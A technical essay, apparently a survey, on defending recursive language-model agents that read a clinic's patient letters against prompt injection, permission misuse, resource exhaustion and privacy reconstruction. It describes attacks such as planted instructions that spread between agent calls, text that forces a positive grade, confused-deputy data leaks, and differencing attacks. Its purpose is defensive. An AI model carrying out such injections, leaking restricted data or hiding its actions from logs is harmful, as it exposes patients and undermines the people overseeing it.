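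Compilers for established languages can supply some of the missing control without a custom interpreter. Garby and colleagues describe TACIT, which lets a model write code in Scala and uses the compiler to stop private data from reaching a forbidden destination. It resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo, although it doesn't separate planning from reading. TypeGuard does something similar in Haskell and resisted all 105 attacks on the messaging tasks, but enforcing its policies reduced the completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. Comparable policies reduce task completion by about as much in CaMeL.

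### Where a sandbox isn't enough

The sandbox argument is convincing about theft, damage and cost, but it doesn't cover wrong answers. A sandbox can't detect that a date filter has swapped the day and the month, or that the code has read only a sample of the archive, as Qwen3-Coder's code did in one RLM test. In λ-RLM's "classify" plan, MAP runs the leaf call on every slice, and the model can't skip any. That is a strong reason to prefer operators for questions about the whole archive.

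Anthropic compares the token use of general code with that of an agent that passes every result through the model's context, so the savings don't favour general code over an operator library. Operators keep intermediate results in variables too, and a list of eight operators takes up very little room. Anthropic also acknowledges that general code needs a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

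General code is therefore more valuable for questions that nobody has asked before than for reading every letter. The clinic could use fixed operators to produce the table of complaints, then let the model write Python to analyse it. The code would work on a few thousand short records, and a mistake in it couldn't make the leaf calls skip a letter.

Checking code before it runs can reduce the remaining errors. *LACUNA* (2026) objects that an RLM runs code unchecked, so a mistake can stop it halfway and leave the stored variables inconsistent. LACUNA has a compiler check the types in each piece of generated code first and returns any errors to the model for correction. This would catch code that returns text where the program needs a list, but not the confusion of day and month, because both are whole numbers. *Harness as a Language* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lets a model write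 the body of a function while the program is running, including calls to further functions of the same kind.

Human review can catch mistakes in meaning. *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, suggests that tools written by agents go through review before they are run. Agents can then use the approved tools freely within set limits. At the clinic, a model could write a function that matches drug changes to later complaints and test it on invented letters. A programmer would then check how it handles dates and names before adding it to the library. After this single review, agents could use the function on all 40,000 letters for every later question.

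## Security risks when one model call starts another

A programmer who reviews a function checks its code, but the letters that later pass through it may still contain planted instructions. Suppose a leaf call in an RLM reads the planted letter and copies the instruction into its list of patients, which the root model's code receives as an ordinary value. The leaf call has no tools, so it can't send the diagnoses anywhere itself. The danger depends on what the root model's code does with the list:

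- If the code only stores, sorts or counts the entries, no model reads the instruction and it has no effect.
- If the code prints the list, the instruction enters the context of the root model, which can write code and start more calls.
- If the code puts the list into the prompt of another sub-call, such as one that merges two lists, that call may follow the instruction and repeat it in its own answer.
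- If the code converts the list with Python's `eval` function, Python runs any program in the text, and no model has to obey anything.

Shared storage also lets sub-calls pass instructions to each other without going through the parent. If they can write notes in a common folder, a call that has read the planted letter can copy its instruction there for the others to read. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages through a package server in a similar way.

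### How often an instruction passes from call to call

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) measured how planted instructions spread through a chain of three email agents. A planted record contained instructions to add seven to a ticket number, print the result and include the procedure in the reply. The second agent received the first agent's reply among its records, together with a new ticket number, and the third agent received the second agent's reply. Because the ticket number changed each time, an agent couldn't succeed by copying an old result.

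The procedure still worked in both later agents in 19 of 72 chains with GPT-6 Luna, and in none with GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol was allowed some reasoning before answering and Luna was allowed none, which may explain part of the difference. The agents' instructions also didn't forbid the extra line, and adding seven is harmless, so a model might be more careful with a request to send out diagnoses.

Xiao also tested DonkeyRail, a public filter that flags an agent's reply when it resembles the records the agent has read. It missed 8 of the 19 replies that spread the procedure and flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies. Raising the threshold reduced the false alarms to 15, but the filter then caught only one of the 19 replies that spread the procedure. At the original threshold, it flagged every reply that correctly quoted or reused a record on request. The clinic could hardly use such a filter,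 because the clinic's leaf calls have to quote the letters so that code can check their findings.

### Keeping free text away from the root model

A more reliable approach is to keep the leaf calls' text away from any model that can act on it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, stores the quarantined model's answers in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names. To show the user a summary of an email, for example, the privileged model asks the controller to display the variable that holds the summary, without reading the summary itself.

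Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's answer in only one case, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller confirms that its answer is one of them. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets text through defeats it. Willison says CaMeL later fixed a flaw in this solution.

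An RLM already stores leaf answers in variables, but its root model can print them. This is hard to prevent when the root model writes general Python, because code can print a stored text in many ways. An operator library can prevent it by not including a print operation. The clinic should also stop the root model from printing three real letters to learn their layout, because one of them could be the planted letter. Invented letters would show the layout just as well.

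*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a simpler version for large collections, called the map-reduce pattern. In its example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The agent starts a separate model call on each file, and that call can only answer whether the file contains an invoice. A second step combines the answers, using either ordinary code that tolerates a few bad inputs or a model that receives only answers in a checked format.

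The format of an answer determines what a planted letter can do to the parent call.

| What the leaf call returns | What a planted letter can still do |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | Reverse the answer |
| A label from a fixed list | Select the wrong label |
| A number within a fixed range | Select the wrong number |
| A number of any length | Hide private text in the digits |
| Free text that no model reads | Mislead the doctor, or show a link that leaks data |
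| Free text that the parent model reads | Anything the parent has permission to do |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a quarantined model return numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a prepared list, because none of these can express a new instruction. The design also caps the length of any list of values, since an attacker could otherwise spell out a message with many small numbers. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model converts each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.

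In three case studies, this method reduced successful injections to zero. That result excludes false information, which Jacob and colleagues don't count as an injection. If a review causes the quarantined model to wrongly return a 10, they don't count that as a successful attack, even if the agent then buys the wrong product.

For the doctor's question, each leaf call could return a letter number along with the same short, fixed-format reply that would limit what a hosted model receives. The program would check that the letter and patient numbers belong to the slice. The doctor will also want to read the wording of the complaint. The program can display it as plain text, with no links or images, and without passing it to the root model.

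### What a false yes can do

The map-reduce pattern doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but add that submitting a real invoice would achieve the same. Similarly, anyone who can get a letter into the clinic's files could invent a side effect in it. No defence against injection would prevent this, but the clinic could check who sent the letter.

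An injection does more damage when a call reads several letters. In a slice of twenty, the planted letter can make the leaf call answer no for the other nineteen, which hides real reactions. A separate call for each letter would prevent this, but if each call needs 500 tokens of instructions, 40,000 calls would use 80 million tokens, compared with about 61 million for slices of twenty. One call per patient is probably a better compromise. The planted letter could then affect only the patient it concerns, and the call would still receive both the drug change in March and the rash in June.

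How much a false yes matters also depends on the doctor's question. If 300 patients had a reaction, one false yes changes the count by a third of a percent. But if the doctor asks whether any patient had a seizure and none did, one false yes changes the answer from no to yes.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) measured how easily planted text can force a positive answer. A model graded solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and automated attackers searched for text that would get the grade "correct" without solving the problem. Each text had to work on many problems.

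They expected that marking the untrusted text as tool output would help, because developers such as OpenAI train their models to give the most authority to the operator's message, less to the user's and the least to tool output. The table shows the average success rate of the attacks for three of the seven models.

| Where the untrusted solution appeared | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-8B |
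|---|---|---|---|
| In one message with everything else | 28% | 58% | 89% |
| In the user's message, apart from the instructions | 43% | 66% | 91% |
| In the user's message, with a warning from the operator | 2% | 36% | 81% |
| In a simulated tool result | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| In a simulated tool result, with warnings | 63% | 28% | 99% |

Marking the text as tool output usually made the attacks on this task more successful. Across all three tasks in the study, it made the models more vulnerable in 29 of 60 comparisons, made them less vulnerable in one, and had no clear effect in the other 30. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to trust tool results because those results are often reliable in training. A plain warning from the operator worked better. It lowered the attack success rate for six of the seven models, although it barely protected Qwen3-8B, which is about the size a small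 clinic could host.

The clinic faces a dilemma because Gros and Gleave suspect that the yes-or-no format made the grading task easier to attack. On another task, with everything in one message, attackers forced GPT-5.4 to give a score of at least 5 out of 10 in only 16% of cases, compared with 81% for Sonnet 4.6. A yes or no is still the safer answer to pass upwards, because a wrong one does limited harm. The clinic can check samples of both the positive and negative answers by hand.

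### Scanning the letters first

The clinic could also use recursion to look for planted letters before the agent reads them. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector called RLM-JB that decodes any disguised text, cuts the input into overlapping segments, and has a separate model call examine each one. A root model then combines the findings, which can reveal an attack split across segments.

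| Model behind the detector | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Shavit reports that GPT-5.2 detected only 59.57% of attacks without this procedure. That comparison needs caution because the same table row lists both a precision of 100%, which means no false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of 1.67%. The tests used 400 attacks, mostly jailbreaks, and 200 harmless prompts written by a language model. Nobody adapted the attacks to the detector, and Shavit works for Silverfort, a security company.

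Even if the rates hold, a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 800 of the clinic's 40,000 letters. DeepSeek's result of no false alarms in 200 prompts doesn't establish a rate of zero, since a detector with a true rate of 1.5% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. If the agent skips flagged letters, each false alarm may cause it to miss a patient, so a person should read those letters. The detector can also take up to three times as long as a single model, which is a reason to scan each letter once when it arrives rather than before every question.

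The detector is itself a call tree that reads hostile text. Each leaf call returns a verdict, a confidence level and extracts that show signs of attack. If the extracts are free text, text from the planted letter can reach the detector's root model.

### Permissions for sub-calls

The clinic's leaf calls have no tools, so a successful injection can at most make the call return a false answer. The risk grows when sub-calls can act. If a sub-call inherits all its parent's permissions, an attacker who controls it can do anything the parent is allowed to do.

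In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined four common systems for building or connecting agents. They ran only LangGraph and read the code or specification of the others. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on what a sub-agent inherits, and MCP's authorization rules gave only partial protection. In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent that inherited its parent's login could perform all of them. When each sub-agent received permission only for its own task, it could perform an average of 1.5. Both figures follow from the setup, the first from the simulation's size and the second from the permission design. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls.

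A sub-call can misuse its authority even when there is no attacker. Suppose a doctor may read only her own patients' letters, but the root model passes her question to a sub-call that can search the whole archive. Security engineers call the sub-call a confused deputy because someone with less authority gets it to use its greater authority for them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in a simulated company with ten different models. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a person who wasn't entitled to it. The specialist agent never asked what that person was allowed to read, although it could have.

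In the 30 runs about staff records, the models never disclosed pay, the most obviously private data, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21. Ma and colleagues then changed the program to pass the requester's permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information leaked and the agents still completed every task.

DelegateGuard applies this idea to whole chains of agents. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, have a program outside the model check every action against a grant, which is a record of what a particular call may do. A call can pass on only a subset of its own grant. The clinic's grants might look like this:

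| | Root model | Sub-call for the 2019 letters | Leaf call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Letters this doctor may read | Those from 2019 | One slice |
| Operations | Read, start calls, display | Read, start calls | Read |
| Destinations | The run's variables, the doctor's screen | The run's variables | The run's variables |
| Further levels of calls | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each grant also names its holder and purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor, so if the root model's grant ends, every grant below it ends too. *AgentCap* (2026) uses signed grants and checks every link in the chain each time, so a sub-call can't rely on an earlier approval.

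Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, in five kinds of office work. Private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. All nine of those leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had permission to post a comment that outsiders could read. The agents completed all the harmless tasks with DelegateGuard in place.

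Any monitor that ignores content must provably make the same decision about a harmless comment and one that contains a secret if everything else is the same. In a separate test, a monitor that looked for the secret stopped every leak but let the agents complete only 20% of their tasks. A clinic avoids the problem if the output can go only to the doctor's screen.

The security of grants also depends on the person who writes the first one. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside web address to the first grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. If the main model call starts only sub-calls that have no tools and can't start further calls, the clinic needs few controls beyond the doctor's own permissions. The extra controls become worthwhile when sub-calls can search, write files or start calls of their own.

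### Letters that waste resources

An attacker may want to use up the agent's resources instead of controlling it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list resource exhaustion among the aims of prompt injection. A planted letter could contain a puzzle that triggers long reasoning, or instructions to check the same facts repeatedly. In Wang's tests, endless checking happened even by accident.

The clinic can calculate how much extra work a letter of 1,500 tokens could cause.

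| What the letter provokes | Extra tokens | Multiple of the letter's length |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that reaches a cap of 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Three retries of its slice | 90,000 | 60 |
| 100,000 tokens of reasoning, with no cap | 100,000 | 67 |
| A second reading of the whole archive | 60 million | 40,000 |

The risk in the last row is by far the worst, and it requires a sub-call that can start other calls. A leaf call can't start others, so with a cap on its reasoning and reply, it can waste very little. The root model could still cause the same damage if it starts a detailed investigation after every yes, because an attacker could plant letters to trigger as many investigations as they want. A fixed limit on follow-up calls for each slice would prevent that.

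A budget for the whole run limits the bill, but an attacker could use it to hide evidence. If the planted letter uses up the budget early, the agent never reads the remaining slices. The letter could also make its leaf call return an invalid answer every time, so that the program gives up on the slice and loses the other nineteen letters in it. After a second failure, the program could read the twenty letters in separate calls, which costs little more than another retry and identifies the letter responsible.

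Defences can cause a similar loss. Xiao cites research in which planted text triggers an agent's safety warnings and makes it refuse legitimate work. The program should therefore count a refusal as an unread slice, never as a "no" answer.

### Tracing an answer back to the letters

If the doctor doubts an entry in the final list, she needs to find the letter it came from. Recursion makes this harder because a parent call usually receives only the child call's answer. In the recursive models that Yang and colleagues trained, only the full record of the run contains the child call's intermediate steps. If the root model has to explain an entry afterwards, its account of the reasoning in the call that produced it is only a guess.

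Details can also change as calls pass results upward. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents passed along news of a discount that nobody had yet approved. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether someone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. At the clinic, a doctor's "possible reaction" could become a confirmed one after two summaries. Two leaf calls that read copies of the same letter may also appear to confirm each other.

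Requiring references in a fixed format helps ensure that they lead to real evidence. Ma and colleagues had a model look for failures in 100 recorded runs. When it had to cite numbered steps in a set format, the citations in 80 of its 81 findings led to real steps, compared with 42 of 87 findings when the same model wrote free text. A real reference can still fail to support the claim, so Ma and colleagues check for support separately.

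For each call, the clinic's program, not the model, should record:

- the call's own number, its parent's number and the time
- the numbers and versions of the letters it received
- the version of its instructions and the name of the model
- its permissions, and any action that the program refused
- the tokens it used and how it ended
- its answer, if this is a label or number, or a reference to the stored text

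At 500 bytes per call, a run with 2,000 leaf calls needs a log of about one megabyte, compared with 240 megabytes for the letters. Dantuluri and Sundi also require a tamper-evident log, in which any later change is detectable, so that an agent can't hide what it did.

Many programs instead log every prompt and reply in full. One run over the archive would create a second copy of all 40,000 letters, often in a place with weaker protection. Removing names from that copy can also remove harmless text. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) tested a trained detector that removes sensitive details as text passes between parts of an agent. The detector kept only 80% of the harmless text in one collection and 75% in another. A log of letter numbers avoids this trade-off because a reader needs separate permission to open the letters.

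Even the short log is private, because a patient number next to a "yes" reveals that the patient reacted to a drug. The clinic could replace each patient number with a keyed hash, a code computed from the number and a secret key, and store the key separately from the log. An ordinary hash wouldn't be enough because it uses no key, so anyone could hash every possible patient number and compare the results with the log. The letter numbers need the same treatment if outsiders could match them to patients.

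## What a series of permitted queries can reveal

Replacing patient numbers with codes protects patients if someone steals the log, but it doesn't stop an authorised user from working out a patient's record from the agent's answers. Suppose the clinic lets an outside researcher ask its agent for counts, but not for names or letters. Every query is read-only and every answer is a single number, but the researcher can still learn one patient's diagnosis by comparing two answers.

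### Differencing

A researcher asks an agent how many patients on a ward have depression, and the agent answers 12. The researcher then asks for the same count excluding Mrs Hall, and the agent answers 11, so the researcher learns that Mrs Hall has depression. If the second answer had also been 12, the researcher would have learned that she does not. This technique is called differencing.

A rule against counts below ten would allow both answers. Banning names wouldn't help much, because the researcher could exclude everyone with Mrs Hall's date of birth, or repeat the first question the day after she goes home. Row-level security doesn't prevent this either if the agent's account is allowed to read every row on the ward. An agent can even expose a patient by accident. If only one patient on the ward is 80 or over, a report that 12 patients have depression and 11 of them are under 80 reveals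 that patient's diagnosis.

The clinic could refuse any question about a group that differs by only a few patients from one already asked about. But someone can still work out individual patients' information by combining the counts for many larger groups, as in solving simultaneous equations. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), which studies databases that people query in ordinary language, reports that fixed rules fail against sophisticated attacks of this kind and also block many harmless questions. The risk depends on the user's earlier questions as well as the current one.

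### Reconstruction from approximate answers

Rounding the counts makes differencing harder, but Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that small errors can't protect a database against enough questions. In their model, each of *n* patients has a secret value, either yes or no. An attacker can choose any group of patients and ask how many have a yes, and each answer may be wrong by up to *E*.

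- If *E* is much smaller than √*n*, an attacker can recover nearly every secret by asking about roughly *n*(log *n*)² random groups. The calculation is practical on an ordinary computer.
- If the attacker can ask about all 2^*n* possible groups, the same is true for any *E* much smaller than *n*, though the calculation may take impossibly long.

The proof works by ruling out wrong guesses. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, every answer is within 5 of the truth, and a guess at the whole database is wrong about 1,000 patients. When the attacker asks for a count over a random half of the patients, some of the guess's errors cancel out, but its count still typically differs from the true one by about 16. A difference of more than 10 proves the guess wrong, and about half of random groups produce one. Each question therefore rules out about half of the remaining guesses that are this bad, so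 about 10,000 questions rule out all of them. Dinur and Nissim find a surviving guess with linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of inequalities.

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, call the general lesson the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes it: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." However, the theorem assumes that the attacker can choose exactly which patients are in each group. A fixed set of counts by drug and year gives an attacker much less information.

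### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer receives. Let *M* be a procedure that includes some randomness, and let *x* and *x*′ be two archives that are identical except that one has an extra record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

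Epsilon (ε) measures privacy loss, so a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the epsilon limit fails.

A count is easy to protect because adding or removing one patient changes it by at most 1. The program adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the average size is 10, so the ward's counts of 12 and 11 might come out as 19 and 4. Any particular answer is at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with Mrs Hall in the count as without her.

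The privacy loss grows with each question. Under the simple composition rule, the epsilons add up, so 100 queries at 0.1 have a total ε of at most 10. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) also states an advanced rule by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan. For *k* queries, it gives

ε_total = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

With *k* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−5, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, for a total of about 5.9. *Lecture 10* (Smith, 2025) explains that the loss under this rule grows with the square root of the number of queries, although this holds only while the second term is small. The rule also covers an agent that chooses each question after reading the previous answers. For ten queries, it gives a worse bound than the simple sum, 1.6 compared with 1. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015)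 proves a tighter bound. This matters because a loose bound reduces usefulness, as Dwork points out in *Differential privacy*.

These totals limit what someone can learn about Mrs Hall from the counts. Suppose the researcher starts by thinking there is a 1% chance that she has depression. The answers can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, apart from the small allowance for δ.

| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | Highest the researcher's estimate could reach |
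|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 100, by the advanced rule | 5.9 | 78% |
| 100, by the simple sum | 10 | 99.6% |

The last two rows give limits for the same 100 answers, so the clinic can use the lower one. The researcher may learn far less than that limit, but the clinic can't promise Mrs Hall that. To keep the simple total at 1, the clinic would need to add noise of about 100 to each count, which is tolerable for 10,000 patients but would make the counts for a single ward useless.

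The program must also reuse its noise when someone repeats a question. If it drew fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers would reduce the typical error from about 14 to 1.4. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in conversations with agents. At one privacy setting, an attacker's error in reconstructing a hidden number fell from 2.8% to 0.6% as queries with fresh noise accumulated, but stayed at 2.9% when the program added noise only once. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) found a similar pattern with disguised business figures. Over 16 linked questions, using a new disguise each time leaked more with each question, while reusing one disguise leaked about as much as a single question. An agent can word the same question in many ways, so the clinic's program should recognise repeats by the group of patients each question selects.

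### Why free text is harder to protect

There is no natural way to decide how much noise to add to free text. Removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, but removing one patient's letter could change every sentence of a summary. A sub-call may also quote a letter word for word, which reveals the whole secret in one answer. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that once a document is in a model's prompt, there is no foolproof way to keep confidential details out of the reply.

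Another problem is that an agent could ask 5,000 questions in one run. At ε = 0.1 each, the total ε would be 500 by simple addition, or about 87 under the advanced composition rule. Even at 87, a patient has practically no guarantee of privacy.

Researchers have nevertheless built differentially private text generators, which add randomness to the model's choice of words. Long answers are difficult because the privacy loss builds up as the model writes. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, reduce the loss by using the private documents only for tokens that need them and letting a model without the documents write the rest. At an ε of about 10, this method gave better answers than a model with no documents.

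*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to hundreds of questions, also at about 10. In one of its methods, the loss for each document depends on how often the system retrieves it, so a letter that is never retrieved incurs no loss. This would help the clinic little, because a question that requires reading the whole archive involves retrieving every letter.

*RAG with Differential Privacy* found its method most effective when many documents support the answer. Differential privacy has to hide a drug reaction that appears in only one letter, so the doctor's list of named patients can't be both differentially private and useful to her. The technique is for results that go to people who, unlike her, aren't entitled to read the letters.

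### Answers that stay inside the run

An agent can make thousands of sub-calls without a matching privacy loss, because the loss depends only on what an observer receives. If 2,000 leaf calls return their findings to variables in the clinic's sandbox and the researcher receives one noisy total, the run uses only as much of the privacy budget as one count. Replies sent to a hosted root model leave the clinic, so they count as disclosures even if the researcher never reads them. An exact coverage statement with letter numbers would be a further disclosure.

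The amount of noise needed also depends on what each leaf call reads. When a call reads twenty letters, removing one could change the model's findings about the other nineteen. The total might then change by twenty or more, so at ε = 0.1 the noise would have to average at least 200. If each call reads one patient's letters and returns a yes or no, removing a patient changes the total by at most 1, and an average noise of 10 is enough.

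The clinic can test for leaks by putting invented letters in a test archive and trying to extract them. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) ran 30 queries against each system it tested. Some prompts asked for text "verbatim" or as raw data, and a milder set did not. Comparing the two sets separates leaks that an attacker provokes from leaks in ordinary use.

### Group sizes, answer caps, quotas and human release

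Most clinics will probably use simpler limits, each of which has a gap.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Counts of one or two patients | The difference between two large groups |
| Cap on answer length | A whole letter in one answer | A letter spread over many answers |
| Limit per user over time | The long series needed for reconstruction | Two well-chosen questions, or several users who share answers |
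| Release by a person | Names and obvious quotations | Results that are revealing only in combination |

A cap on the length of answers slows a leak by an amount that can be calculated. If a token is one of 100,000 possibilities, it carries at most about 17 bits of information, so a letter of 1,500 tokens carries at most about 25,000 bits. Someone limited to yes-or-no answers might need about 25,000 of them to copy the letter, but only one to learn whether Mrs Hall has depression.

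A limit over time must cover all of a user's runs, but call budgets in agent software usually reset with each question. A reviewer who approves results can compare each one with the clinic's earlier releases only if the clinic keeps them together and there are few enough to read. The reviewer should therefore check the final tables, not thousands of intermediate answers. Combining these limits with a fixed menu of groups would stop most casual attempts, although it wouldn't provide a mathematical guarantee.

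### Clio and the limits of grouping

AI companies face the same problem when they study their users' conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system, which uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details. The system groups similar conversations, drops small groups, and has a model write a title and summary for each remaining group. Another model then checks the summaries for private information.

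Analyzing conversations in groups can be almost as accurate as analyzing them individually. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) compared the two approaches, using Clio's groups, and got similar results for many questions, such as how much different occupations use AI.

The protection is less certain. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack on a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. The attacker could add conversations and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named a disease for 65% of targets, and 98% of those answers were right. With Claude models, the attacker named one for only 17% of targets but was always right. Guessing without Clio's summaries gave the right disease for 22% of targets. In a separate test, the checking model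 flagged none of the 163 summaries that had leaked a disease.

Larger collections were safer. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack worked on 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic analyses far more conversations than that, and Annamalai and colleagues say an attacker might have to insert millions of conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside audit done for it had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outside researchers, or people they know, planting conversations to expose someone. The clinic's archive of 40,000 letters is closer in size to their test collections than to Anthropic's.

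### What private summaries lose

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private alternative built at Google. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and when it checks the size of each group. A model then picks at most five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only the most common keywords, so it cannot quote the conversations.

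The table shows how many of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. Each total for ε is the simple sum of the ε values for the four parts of the procedure.

| Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

As the noise increased, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model judge still preferred the private summaries 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 on average when rated separately. A summary can also read well even when the collection is missing whole topics. If a clinic used this method, rare side effects would probably be the first topics to disappear.

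In the *CLIOPATRA* tests with Claude models, Urania reduced the share of correct disease claims from 100% to 48% at an ε of 25. Kairouz worked on both papers, so an independent test would be useful. Urania protects single conversations rather than people, so a patient with ten letters, each with an ε of 0.1, can reach a total ε of 1.

In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) lose less information by deciding in advance which questions matter. A model sorts each record into categories, such as symptom and test, and the program then publishes a table of artificial rows with approximately the same statistics. At an ε of 1, a system using SHIP's table correctly answered 63% of questions about a public collection of chats, compared with 45% for the best earlier method and 6% for Urania, which was built for open-ended exploration. SHIP's score didn't rise when ε increased to 10, so much of the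 remaining error presumably comes from sorting text into categories. It also did badly on long sequences of topics, so it may not suit a clinic that wants to follow patients through several changes of drug.

A very small ε is practical with enough data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on a random sample of 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini and kept the total ε to 0.04 or less. They dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations and could describe the main ways people edit images, but the noise kept them from precisely comparing how complex people's wording was. If the clinic divided a total ε of 0.04 equally among 100 counts, each count would need noise of about 2,500, which would hide a side effect that 300 patients had reported.

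SHIP's approach solves the problem of repeated questions. Once the clinic has published a differentially private table, an agent can query it any number of times without further privacy loss, because the queries no longer use the letters. Each updated table adds to the total privacy loss, so the clinic might publish one a year instead of one a day.
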